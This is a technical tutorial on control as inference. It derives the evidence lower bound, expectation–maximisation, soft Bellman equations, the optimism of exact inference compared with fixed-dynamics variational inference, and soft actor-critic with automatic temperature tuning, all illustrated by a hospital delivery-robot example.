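# Learning a policy, a reward and a noise model together: the evidence lower bound in control as inference

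## The decision problem, entropy and the evidence lower bound

Control as inference treats sequential decision-making as a problem of probability. It assumes that the behaviour was optimal and infers which actions produced it, rather than searching directly for the actions that earn the most reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, lists several names under which researchers have explored the idea, including Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and finds that they all share the same framework and objective. The appeal is largely practical, because statisticians' methods for approximate inference can then be applied to control problems.

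Exact inference usually requires too much computation, so most of these methods maximise an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the observations. In control, the bound contains an expected reward and an entropy, which measures how random the behaviour is. Researchers have since extended it to harder cases, in which nobody has specified the reward and the people who demonstrate or judge the behaviour make mistakes.

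### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution p(s₁) over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and dynamics p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the agent sees the full state. If the agent sees only part of the state, or a noisy version of it, the problem is partially observable, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls solving it exactly "wildly intractable".

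A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and its probability is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent controls only the π factors. The rest belong to the environment.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all trajectories, weighted by p(τ). Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Levine leaves γ out of the formulas by moving it into the dynamics, so that at every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ and there are no further rewards.

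A delivery robot at a junction in a hospital has one decision to make, whether to take the short corridor or the long one. The short corridor gets it to the ward on time with probability 0.9, the long corridor with probability 0.1. An on-time delivery earns a reward of 10 and a late one earns nothing, so the average reward is 9 for the short corridor and 1 for the long one. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, the trajectory "short corridor, on time" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the expected return is 5. A robot that takes the short corridor nine times in ten has an expected return of 8.2, and one that always takes it has an expected return of 9. Randomness only lowers the expected return here, so an objective needs a separate term to reward it.

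### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

The entropy of a distribution q is

H(q) = −Σ q(z) log q(z)

with natural logarithms here and below. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The coin-tossing robot's policy has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693, the nine-in-ten policy 0.325, and the policy that always takes the short corridor 0. For continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy can then be negative: a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.1 has entropy log 0.1 ≈ −2.30.

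The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. Let q be the coin toss (0.5, 0.5) and p the nine-in-ten policy (0.9, 0.1). Then KL(q ‖ p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511. Swapping q and p gives about 0.368, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also fails the triangle inequality, as *Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum* (2023) points out.

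The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters when q has to approximate a complicated p. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalises q for putting probability where p has almost none, so q usually gathers around one peak of p and misses the others (Lu, 2026, *Generative Models*). Minimising KL(p ‖ q) instead spreads q across everything that p allows. Maximising the evidence lower bound over q minimises KL(q ‖ p), so the resulting approximations tend to be too narrow.

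### Two derivations of the bound

Suppose a model gives the joint probability p(x, z) of an observation x and a latent variable z, an unobserved variable that helped to produce x. Inference means computing the posterior, p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x). The denominator p(x), called the evidence, can be hard to compute because it is a sum (or integral) of p(x, z) over every possible z. In an example from *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), each of n data points belongs to one of K clusters, so the evidence has Kⁿ terms, or 10¹⁰⁰ for ten clusters and a hundred points.

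Variational inference replaces the sum with an optimisation. We choose a family of manageable distributions q(z), called variational distributions, and search for the one closest to the posterior.

One route to the objective uses Jensen's inequality. For a concave function such as the logarithm, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose log is 1.61, while the logs of 1 and 9 average 1.10. To apply this, multiply and divide by q inside the sum, which turns the evidence into an average over q:

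log p(x) = log Σ q(z) [p(x, z) / q(z)] ≥ Σ q(z) log [p(x, z) / q(z)]

The right-hand side is the ELBO. Splitting the logarithm gives its most useful form:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(x, z)] + H(q)

where E_q means the average over z drawn from q. (If q gives zero probability to some possible z, the first equality also becomes "at least as large as", and the bound still holds.)

Jensen's inequality leaves open how much the step throws away. A second derivation, with no inequality in it, settles that. By the definition of the posterior, log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x) for every z. Add and subtract log q(z), then average over q:

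log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)]

The first average is the ELBO and the second is a KL divergence, so

log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The gap between log p(x) and the ELBO is the divergence from q to the posterior. This divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x). Because log p(x) does not depend on q, adjusting q to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, even though we cannot compute the divergence itself without knowing p(x).

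For example, suppose a nurse on the ward knows that the robot tosses a fair coin at the junction, sees that a delivery has arrived on time (x), and wonders which corridor it came through (z). The joint probability of x and z is 0.45 for the short corridor and 0.05 for the long one. The evidence is the sum of these, 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. The posterior is (0.9, 0.1). Three candidates for q compare as follows, with figures rounded to three decimals.

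| q (short, long) | Average log joint | Entropy | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.799 | 0 | −0.799 | 0.105 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | −1.018 | 0.325 | −0.693 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.897 | 0.693 | −1.204 | 0.511 |

The average log joint alone is highest when q puts all its probability on the short corridor. Adding the entropy moves the maximum to the true posterior, so the objective needs both terms. Control as inference uses the same method, but replaces the nurse's on-time delivery with an optimality variable, a yes/no variable for whether a step was optimal.

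Blei and colleagues also write the ELBO as E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z)), where p(z) is the prior, the model's distribution over z before any observation. A good q gives high probability to values of z that make the observed x likely, while staying close to the prior.

### Expectation–maximisation

So far the model itself was known. Often it has a parameter θ that someone must estimate as well, and the ELBO then depends on both q and θ. Expectation–maximisation (EM) is the classic procedure for this case. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave it its general form, although Lu notes earlier uses in particular problems. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both of its steps climb one function, which is the ELBO:

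- E-step: hold θ fixed and choose the q that maximises the ELBO. The best q is the posterior under the current θ, and it closes the gap.
- M-step: hold q fixed and choose the θ that maximises the ELBO. The entropy of q does not involve θ, so only the average log joint matters.

*Variational Bayes In Private Settings (VIPS)* (2016) explains why a full round can never lower the log-likelihood log p_θ(x). After the E-step, the bound equals the log-likelihood at the old θ. The M-step cannot lower the bound, and the log-likelihood at the new θ is at least as large as the bound.

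Suppose now that the nurse does not know the probability θ that the robot takes the short corridor. Of 100 deliveries, 74 came on time. Starting from θ = 0.5, the E-step assigns each on-time delivery to the short corridor with probability 0.9 and each late one with probability 0.1. The M-step averages these probabilities: (74 × 0.9 + 26 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.692. Two more rounds give 0.757 and 0.781, and the sequence converges to 0.8, the value at which the model predicts that 74 per cent of deliveries come on time. The log-likelihood per delivery rises from −0.693 to −0.590, then −0.576, and converges to −0.573.

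Lu contrasts EM with a cruder scheme that assigns every observation to its most probable z. Here that scheme would assign all 74 on-time deliveries to the short corridor and all 26 late ones to the long corridor, so its estimate of θ would reach 0.74 and stay there. The estimate is wrong because the scheme discards the uncertainty that the entropy term preserves.

EM may stop at a local maximum, so practitioners run it from several starting points. It also needs the exact posterior in the E-step. If q is restricted to a family that does not contain the posterior, the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood never closes. Each round still raises the bound, but the log-likelihood may fall, because part of the rise may come from a θ whose posterior is easier to approximate. Blei and colleagues similarly warn that choosing between models by their ELBOs sometimes works in practice but has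 no theoretical justification. Partial steps are harmless, however. Neal and Hinton used the shared objective to justify updating q for one hidden variable at a time, which converged faster than standard EM in a mixture-estimation problem.

### What may be unknown, and what "noise" means

Three parts of a decision problem may be unknown. The policy is usually unknown, since the aim is to find it. The reward may be unknown too. Many people could demonstrate considerate driving, for example, but few could write a formula for it. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, count unknown reward among six complex variants of reinforcement learning. When the data come from people, the size of their errors may also be unknown. An algorithm can treat any of the three as a latent variable, with a distribution q over its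 values, or as a parameter θ with one best value.

When several unknowns are estimated from the same data, different combinations of values can fit equally well, and better optimisation cannot show which is right. The nurse's 74 on-time deliveries fit a robot that takes the short corridor 80 per cent of the time, with an on-time rate of 0.9 by that route and 0.1 by the other. They also fit a robot that takes it 74 per cent of the time, with rates of 1 and 0. If the rates are unknown, even a million more deliveries would not distinguish these two possibilities. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, so θ is not identifiable here.

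The word "noise" has several meanings in this field. It can mean randomness that the designer adds to the policy on purpose, either as a probability for each action or as a random input to a neural network that computes the action. It can also mean a demonstrator's error, as when a person intends action a but their hand slips and the robot executes u, or a wrong label, as when someone comparing two answers marks the worse one as better. An entropy term encourages randomness in the policy, whereas slips and wrong labels are defects in the data. An algorithm that mistakes a demonstrator's tremor for intended variety will learn to reproduce it. Murphy uses the word in two further senses. System noise is chance in the environment, which the dynamics p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) already cover, and observation noise is error in the agent's sensors, which is irrelevant as long as the agent sees the state.

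## A known reward and a risky action: exact inference compared with the variational bound

In the simplest case someone has specified the reward and the dynamics, and only the policy is missing. To turn this into a problem of inference, the model needs an observation that carries information about reward. The optimality variable Oₜ (1 for an optimal step, 0 otherwise) serves as that observation:

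p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

Nobody observes these variables, so we set them all to 1 (written O = 1 below). A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards in the formula must be zero or less. Levine notes that this is a weak requirement, because if rewards have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them.

The exponential turns sums of rewards into products of probabilities, so the posterior over trajectories has a simple form:

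p(τ | O = 1) ∝ p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))

Here p(a | s) is the action prior, the probability of each action before we condition on optimality. If the dynamics are deterministic and the action prior is uniform, all feasible trajectories of a given length have the same prior probability. A trajectory's posterior probability then increases with its return, by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 for each extra unit of reward.

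*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) traces the idea to several origins. Attias introduced planning as inference in 2003, and Toussaint and Storkey extended it in 2006. Also in 2006, Todorov showed that inference solves a certain class of control problems, which led to KL control, later developed further by Kappen and colleagues. Ziebart reached a similar formulation in 2010 from the principle of maximum entropy, and Levine's 2018 tutorial combined this work into the form used here. The early methods performed different computations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) observes that Attias looked for the single most probable plan, while Toussaint and Storkey treated the policy as a parameter and fitted it by EM.

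### Backward messages and soft values

The best action now depends on how likely the rest of the trajectory is to be optimal. Two "backward messages" hold that probability, one for a state and action together and one for a state alone:

βₜ(s, a) = p(Oₜ, …, O_T all equal 1 | sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

βₜ(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) βₜ(s, a)

At the last step, β_T(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)). Each earlier message follows from the one after it:

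βₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′)

A single backward pass through the process computes all the messages βₜ. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior policy at step t, p(a | s) βₜ(s, a) / βₜ(s). Given the state s, this policy does not depend on earlier steps, because the process is Markov.

The messages look more familiar as logarithms. Let Q(s, a) = log βₜ(s, a) and V(s) = log βₜ(s), leaving out the time index. Then

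V(s) = log Σₐ p(a | s) exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the largest Q available in state s. Here a "soft" maximum takes the place of the largest Q: when one action is far better than the others, it dominates the sum. Hence the names soft Q-function and soft value function.

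The equation for Q departs more worryingly from ordinary reinforcement learning, which averages V(s′) over the possible next states. This equation exponentiates V(s′), averages, and takes the logarithm, which gives more weight to the best outcomes. By Jensen's inequality, the result is never below the plain average, and for small variances it exceeds that average by about half the variance of V(s′). Levine warns that one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when the likely outcomes are terrible, so an agent that follows this Q-function seeks risk.

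### The long corridor again

Suppose the short corridor in the hospital is closed. If the robot takes the long corridor, it reaches the ward on time with probability 0.1, for a reward of 10, and otherwise gets 0. It can instead call a porter, who is certain to deliver on time, but troubling the porter reduces the reward to 7. After we subtract the maximum reward of 10, calling the porter gives −3 for certain. The long corridor gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9, an average of −9. The action prior gives each option a probability of one half.

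The porter is better by 6 on average. Exact inference nevertheless favours the corridor:

- porter: β = e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498, so Q = −3
- corridor: β = 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.1000, so Q ≈ −2.30

The posterior probability of the corridor is 0.1000 / (0.1000 + 0.0498), or about 67 per cent. A robot that chose the corridor with this probability would have an expected reward of −7.01.

There is no mistake in the arithmetic. The calculation answers the question "given that everything turned out optimally, what did the robot probably do?", and an optimal result is twice as likely after the corridor as after the porter. But conditioning on optimality alters the dynamics as well as the policy:

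p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′) / E[exp V(s′)]

Under the posterior, a robot that takes the corridor arrives on time with probability 0.9996, but the real probability is 0.1. The posterior policy makes sense only if the corridor is as reliable as the posterior implies, and the robot cannot make it so. Nuijten and colleagues call this problem optimistic inference.

How much the optimism of exact inference matters depends on how far apart the rewards are. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) works through a one-step choice in which each action earns either 0 or 1. If the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then by Tolpin's formulas the better action is chosen 68.5 per cent of the time under exact inference and 69.0 per cent if we average the rewards before exponentiating. That difference hardly matters, but in the hospital example the possible rewards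 are ten units apart, and the optimism reverses the choice.

### The bound with fixed dynamics

Structured variational inference removes the optimism by restricting q. It copies the starting distribution and the dynamics from the real environment and leaves only the policy free:

q(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The evidence lower bound is E_q[log p(O = 1, τ) − log q(τ)], with the trajectory as the latent variable. Both logarithms contain log p(s₁) and the same dynamics terms, which cancel:

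ELBO(π) = E_q Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + log p(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

If the prior is uniform over |A| actions, log p(a | s) is the constant −log |A|. The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy. Over T steps, therefore,

ELBO(π) = E_q Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ))] − T log |A|

Apart from the constant, this is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which is expected reward plus policy entropy. The entropy comes from the −log q term found in every evidence lower bound, so it doesn't have to be added separately to encourage exploration. Because of the restriction on q, the objective includes only the entropy of the policy and gives no bonus for randomness in the environment.

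To maximise the bound, start at the last step. In state s, the part that depends on the policy is

Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)] = V(s) − KL(π ‖ π*)

where V(s) = log Σₐ p(a | s) exp r(s, a), and π*(a | s) = p(a | s) exp(r(s, a) − V(s)). Because V(s) does not depend on π, the best choice is π = π*, which makes the divergence zero and leaves V(s) as the value of the state. One step earlier, the robot can expect the average of V(s′) under the real dynamics. Repeating the argument backwards gives the soft Bellman equations:

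Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ p(a | s) exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The variational bound differs from exact inference only in using E[V(s′)] instead of log E[exp V(s′)]. For the corridor, Q falls from −2.30 to −9, and the robot chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁶), about 0.25 per cent. Without the entropy term, the robot would always call the porter.

| | Exact posterior | Fixed dynamics |
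|---|---|---|
| Q for the porter | −3 | −3 |
| Q for the corridor | −2.30 | −9 |
| Probability of choosing the corridor | 66.8% | 0.25% |
| Assumed chance of arriving on time by the corridor | 99.96% | 10% |
| Real expected reward of the policy | −7.01 | −3.01 |
| Log evidence, or best bound | −2.59 | −3.69 |

### The gap

The log evidence is log(½ × 0.0498 + ½ × 0.1000) = −2.59, and the best bound is log(½e⁻³ + ½e⁻⁹) = −3.69. The gap of 1.10 comes from the restriction on q and equals the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior.

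The difference between the two policies contributes 1.083 to the divergence, and the difference between the real and the posterior dynamics contributes 0.017. The dynamics difference is large (6.70) once the robot is in the corridor, but under q the robot goes there only once in 400 decisions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, include only the policy part when they split the log evidence into a bound and a divergence. Their split is complete if the dynamics are deterministic, but here it omits the 0.017. The omission would matter more for other policies. For example, if q used the exact posterior's policy with the real dynamics, the bound would drop to −7.06, and the whole gap of 4.47 would come from the dynamics.

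With deterministic dynamics and a known starting state, both parts can vanish. Each action then has only one possible successor, so conditioning on optimality cannot change the transition probabilities, and the restricted q can match the posterior exactly. With random dynamics, the bound can be tight only if all the successors the robot might reach from a given state and action have the same soft value.

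In variational inference, statisticians usually restrict q because exact inference takes too much computation, and they would close the resulting gap if they could. In the hospital example, exact inference takes one line of arithmetic, but closing the gap would send the robot back down the corridor.

### The action prior and the discount factor

With a general prior, the bound is the expected reward minus the KL divergence from the policy to the prior at each step. The policy therefore departs from the prior only when the gain in expected reward outweighs the increase in KL divergence. If the prior gave the corridor a probability of 0.99, the policy with fixed dynamics would choose it about 20 per cent of the time, even though its expected reward is 6 lower. Levine treats the prior as uniform without loss of generality, because adding log p(a | s) to the reward has the same effect as using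 a non-uniform prior.

A uniform prior leaves the optimal policy unchanged only when every policy makes the same number of decisions. In an example from Tolpin where the number varies, one action ends the process with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and returns the agent to the same choice with probability one half. Maximising reward plus entropy without a prior selects the ending action only 55 per cent of the time, because each return to the choice adds entropy. Including a uniform prior subtracts log 2 at each decision and raises this probability to 65 per cent.

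Discounting also depends on whether the dynamics are fixed. If they are, moving γ into the dynamics, as before, turns E[V(s′)] in the soft Bellman equation into γE[V(s′)], the ordinary discounted value. Under exact inference, the corresponding term is log(γE[exp V(s′)] + 1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the next state is certain to have a value of −10. Ordinary discounting gives −9. The exact formula gives −2.30, the same as for the corridor, because the posterior is almost certain that the process ends before the loss arrives.

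*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) puts the discount in the optimality variable instead, in a model of choice among options whose rewards drift over time. The probability of optimality at step t is σ(γᵗ⁻¹rₜ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). As t grows, this probability approaches one half whatever the reward, so distant steps have little influence on the posterior. The formula leaves the dynamics unchanged and allows positive rewards. However, the log-probability is no longer proportional to the reward, so the soft Bellman equations above do not apply.

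### Is fixing the dynamics a principle or a repair?

Levine introduces the restriction as a simple fix and concedes that it is somewhat unsatisfying until he links it to structured variational inference. That link shows that the result is a valid lower bound, but it does not explain why a looser bound should give better decisions.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues offer a better justification. They compare kinds of inference by writing each as the maximisation of a variational objective, and they include a risk parameter λ. Their objective for an agent that values policy entropy with weight α (the temperature, whose tuning belongs to the next section) is

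E_q[return] + α × (policy entropy) − (1/λ) × KL(dynamics in q ‖ real dynamics)

In this form, q may alter the dynamics but incurs a penalty for doing so. Setting λ = 1 and α = 1 gives exact inference, where the penalty for assuming improbable luck is only the divergence from the real dynamics. As λ approaches zero, the penalty becomes infinite, so the best q keeps the real dynamics. This risk-neutral limit gives structured variational inference without having to fix q's dynamics by hand.

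Exact inference has a second defect, which follows from the same formula. It requires α = 1/λ, so making the policy less random also makes it more risk-seeking. In the hospital example, halving the temperature raises the exact posterior's probability of the corridor from 67 to 98 per cent. With fixed dynamics, the same change lowers the probability from 0.25 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent.

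Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also define "planning inference", which optimizes the policy without rewarding its entropy. For the corridor and the porter, the objectives lead to the following choices.

| Objective | Probability of the corridor |
|---|---|
| Most probable action and outcome together | 100% |
| Most probable action, summing over outcomes | 100% |
| Planning inference, λ = 1 | 100% |
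| Exact posterior over actions | 66.8% |
| Evidence lower bound with fixed dynamics, α = 1 | 0.25% |
| Planning inference, λ → 0 | 0% |

Planning inference switches from the porter to the corridor when λ passes about 0.77. Removing the policy entropy does not reduce the optimism, and at λ = 1 it makes the choice worse.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "planning correction" that removes the policy entropy from the objective, and equates the result with maximising expected reward. The equivalence holds only if q also keeps the real dynamics. If q can change them, the corrected objective is planning inference with λ = 1, and the robot always takes the corridor. The paper's experiments cannot settle whether the correction maximises expected reward, because success in them depended mainly on gathering information about an unknown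 layout. Over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds, the correction raised the success rate from 51.9 to 54.5 per cent in one (with overlapping confidence intervals) and from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent in another, and made no difference in the third.

The earlier tests by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues are also indirect. On 5,000 small random problems, their approximate planning algorithm chose better actions than the standard kinds of inference when the dynamics were very random, but worse actions than the best of them when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. But the reward was all or nothing, and with only two possible returns, risk-seeking and risk-neutral agents both maximise the probability of success. The problems therefore mostly test whether a method plans to react to chance events.

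The mathematical evidence for this tilt is stronger than the experimental evidence. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds it in a model whose dynamics are themselves uncertain. Without the structured constraint, the optimal dynamics factor in q favours high-value successor states. Tolpin avoids the problem by treating the whole policy as the latent variable and weighting each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return. Because this method averages over chance before taking the exponential, lucky outcomes get no extra weight, and the corridor again receives 0.25 per cent. The method needs neither optimality variables nor a restriction on q, but over several steps it is not equivalent to the maximum-entropy objective. In Tolpin's repeated-choice example, it selects the ending action 73 per cent of the time, because a sampled policy commits the agent to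 the same action each time it comes back to the choice.

Holding the dynamics fixed is thus a principled step in control, because it states which parts of a trajectory the agent chooses. For inference alone it is an ad hoc correction, since Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish the agent's choices from chance. It would also be wrong for some systems. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, discuss processes in which a control steers a randomly drifting state, and the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled paths equals a quadratic control cost. The controller acts by changing the dynamics in these processes, and the divergence measures the effort this takes.

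## Soft actor-critic: the bound with a known reward and an adjustable temperature

The hospital robot had two options and known dynamics, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to maximise the bound. A walking robot's actions are continuous torques, and nobody can write down exactly how its feet will slip. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises the same bound approximately in such problems, using neural networks that learn from recorded experience. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* and revised it later that year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The reward is still known, in that the environment returns r(s, a) after every action. The temperature α, which has mostly stayed at 1 so far, is now adjustable.

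### What the temperature does

The temperature enters through the optimality variable. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLAG*, both divide the reward by α before exponentiating it:

p(O = 1 | s, a) ∝ exp(r(s, a) / α)

The bound with fixed dynamics then contains r/α in place of r. Multiplying it by α does not change which policy is best and, apart from a constant, gives the maximum-entropy objective with an adjustable weight on entropy:

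E_q Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))]

The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α). If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the policy takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent, at α = 1. This probability rises to 99.995 per cent at α = 0.1 and falls to 52 per cent at α = 10.

The reward and the temperature affect the optimal policy only through their ratio. If we keep α at 1 and multiply every reward by 10, the Q-values become 10 and 0, and the better action again gets a probability of 99.995 per cent. With α fixed, changing the units of reward therefore changes the optimal policy, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the same policy is optimal whether rewards are measured in dollars or cents.

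The first SAC paper used this equivalence to leave out α and tune a reward scale instead. The scale was 5 (a temperature of 0.2) for four simulated bodies with 3 to 8 action dimensions, and 20 and 10 (temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1) for two versions of a humanoid. On the four-legged Ant, a scale that was too small left the policy nearly uniform. When the scale was too large, the policy improved quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck at a poor solution.

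### Soft policy iteration

SAC approximates an exact procedure called soft policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. *Evaluation* holds the policy fixed and computes its soft Q-function:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = E_π[Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)]

These equations resemble the soft Bellman equations of the previous section, but they describe the agent's current policy rather than the best one. Applying them repeatedly converges from any starting guess because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Q(s, a) includes the policy's entropy at later states but not at s, which the second step adds.

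*Improvement* holds Q fixed and, in each state, chooses the policy with the smallest KL divergence to exp(Q/α)/Z, where the partition function Z(s) makes the exponentials integrate to 1. This step maximises the bound, by the same rearrangement as in the previous section, now with a temperature:

E_π[Q(s, a)] + α H(π) = α log Z(s) − α KL(π ‖ exp(Q/α)/Z)

If the policy must come from a limited family, such as Gaussians, the step finds the family's closest member.

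The old policy was itself a candidate for the new one, so the new policy scores at least as well against the old Q-function in every state. Substituting this inequality into the equation for Q, one time step after another, shows that the new policy's soft Q-values are nowhere lower than the old ones. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that the procedure converges to the best policy in the family. Their proof assumes a finite set of actions and adjusts the policy in each state separately. A network that outputs torques and shares its weights across states meets neither condition. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) nonetheless still builds on the scheme.

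Soft Q-learning, an earlier algorithm from *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), estimates the *optimal* soft Q-function directly, replacing the sum over actions in V(s) with an estimate from samples. A second network learns to draw actions from exp(Q/α). Haarnoja and colleagues point out that convergence depends on how closely this sampler matches its target. SAC's Q-function instead evaluates whatever policy the agent has, so a limited policy is not in itself an error.

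### One round of training

SAC uses two kinds of network, an *actor* for the policy and a *critic* for Q. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which held a million transitions in the first paper. The networks are trained on random batches of 256 transitions from the buffer. Old transitions remain usable because the reward and next state depend on the state and action, not on which policy chose the action.

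The critic minimises the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target:

y = r + γ [Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The action a′ is sampled from the current policy, and Q̄ is a slowly moving average of past critics, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. SAC trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates, because the actor is trained towards actions with high Q-values and would therefore favor those that a single critic overrates. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the two critics give 10 and 10.4 for the next action, α is 0.2 and the log-density of a′ is −0.5, then y = 1 + 0.99 × (10 + 0.1) = 10.999. In the first paper, SAC also trained a separate network for V, which proved unnecessary in the second.

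The actor minimises the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a) over states from the buffer and actions from the policy. This is the KL divergence above, multiplied by α and without the constant. Its gradient is awkward to compute because the parameters being adjusted also determine which actions enter the average. The *reparameterisation trick* instead takes the randomness from a noise variable ε, drawn from a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on the parameters. The network computes a mean μ(s) and a spread σ(s), and the action is a fixed function of μ(s), σ(s) and ε. For a given ε, the action changes smoothly with the parameters, so the gradient of Q can pass through the action to the parameters.

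The older alternative, the likelihood-ratio estimator, uses the value of Q at each sampled action but not its slope. In a one-dimensional example with Q(a) = −(a − 3)² and a = μ + ε, both methods estimate the true gradient at μ = 0, which is 6, without bias. A single-sample estimate has variance 4 with reparameterisation and 222 with the likelihood ratio, or 78 after subtracting the best constant from Q.

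Motors have limits, so SAC squashes the Gaussian sample x = μ(s) + σ(s)ε into the interval (−1, 1) with a = tanh(x). Squashing crowds probability together near the ends, and the log-density needs a correction for each dimension:

log π(a | s) = log N(x; μ, σ²) − log(1 − tanh² x)

At x = 2 the correction adds 2.65. Without it, the actor could increase its computed entropy without limit by widening the Gaussian, even though the real actions would pile up near ±1. The correction limits entropy to at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 per dimension, the value for a uniform distribution on [−1, 1].

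| Component | Relation to the bound |
|---|---|
| Actor update | Raises the bound, taking the critic as correct |
| Critic update | Estimates the bound's future terms for the current policy |
| Squashed Gaussian | Restricts the variational distribution |
| Reparameterisation | Engineering: a less noisy gradient of the same objective |
| Replay buffer | Engineering: reuses data, but changes how much each state counts |
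| Averaged target critic | Engineering: steadier training |
| Twin critics | Engineering: a deliberate lean towards low estimates |

If the critic overestimates Q, the value that the actor maximises can exceed the log evidence, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Haarnoja and colleagues say that one advantage of the objective is that it preserves several near-optimal ways of acting, but a Gaussian policy has only one peak, which Kim and colleagues regard as a fundamental limit.

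### Tuning the temperature automatically

A good temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and grows during training as the policy improves. In their second paper, Haarnoja and colleagues therefore specify how random the policy should be and let the algorithm find α. The algorithm maximises expected reward subject to an average policy entropy of at least H̄. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can still be precise in some states and random in others.

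For a single decision, a multiplier α ≥ 0 turns the constraint into a penalty:

min over α, max over π: E_π[r] + α (H(π) − H̄)

With α fixed, αH̄ is a constant, so the inner problem is the maximum-entropy objective. Its solution is the policy proportional to exp(r/α), which makes the multiplier α the temperature. The derivative with respect to α is H(π) − H̄, so gradient descent lowers α when the policy's entropy is above the target H̄ and raises it when the entropy is below.

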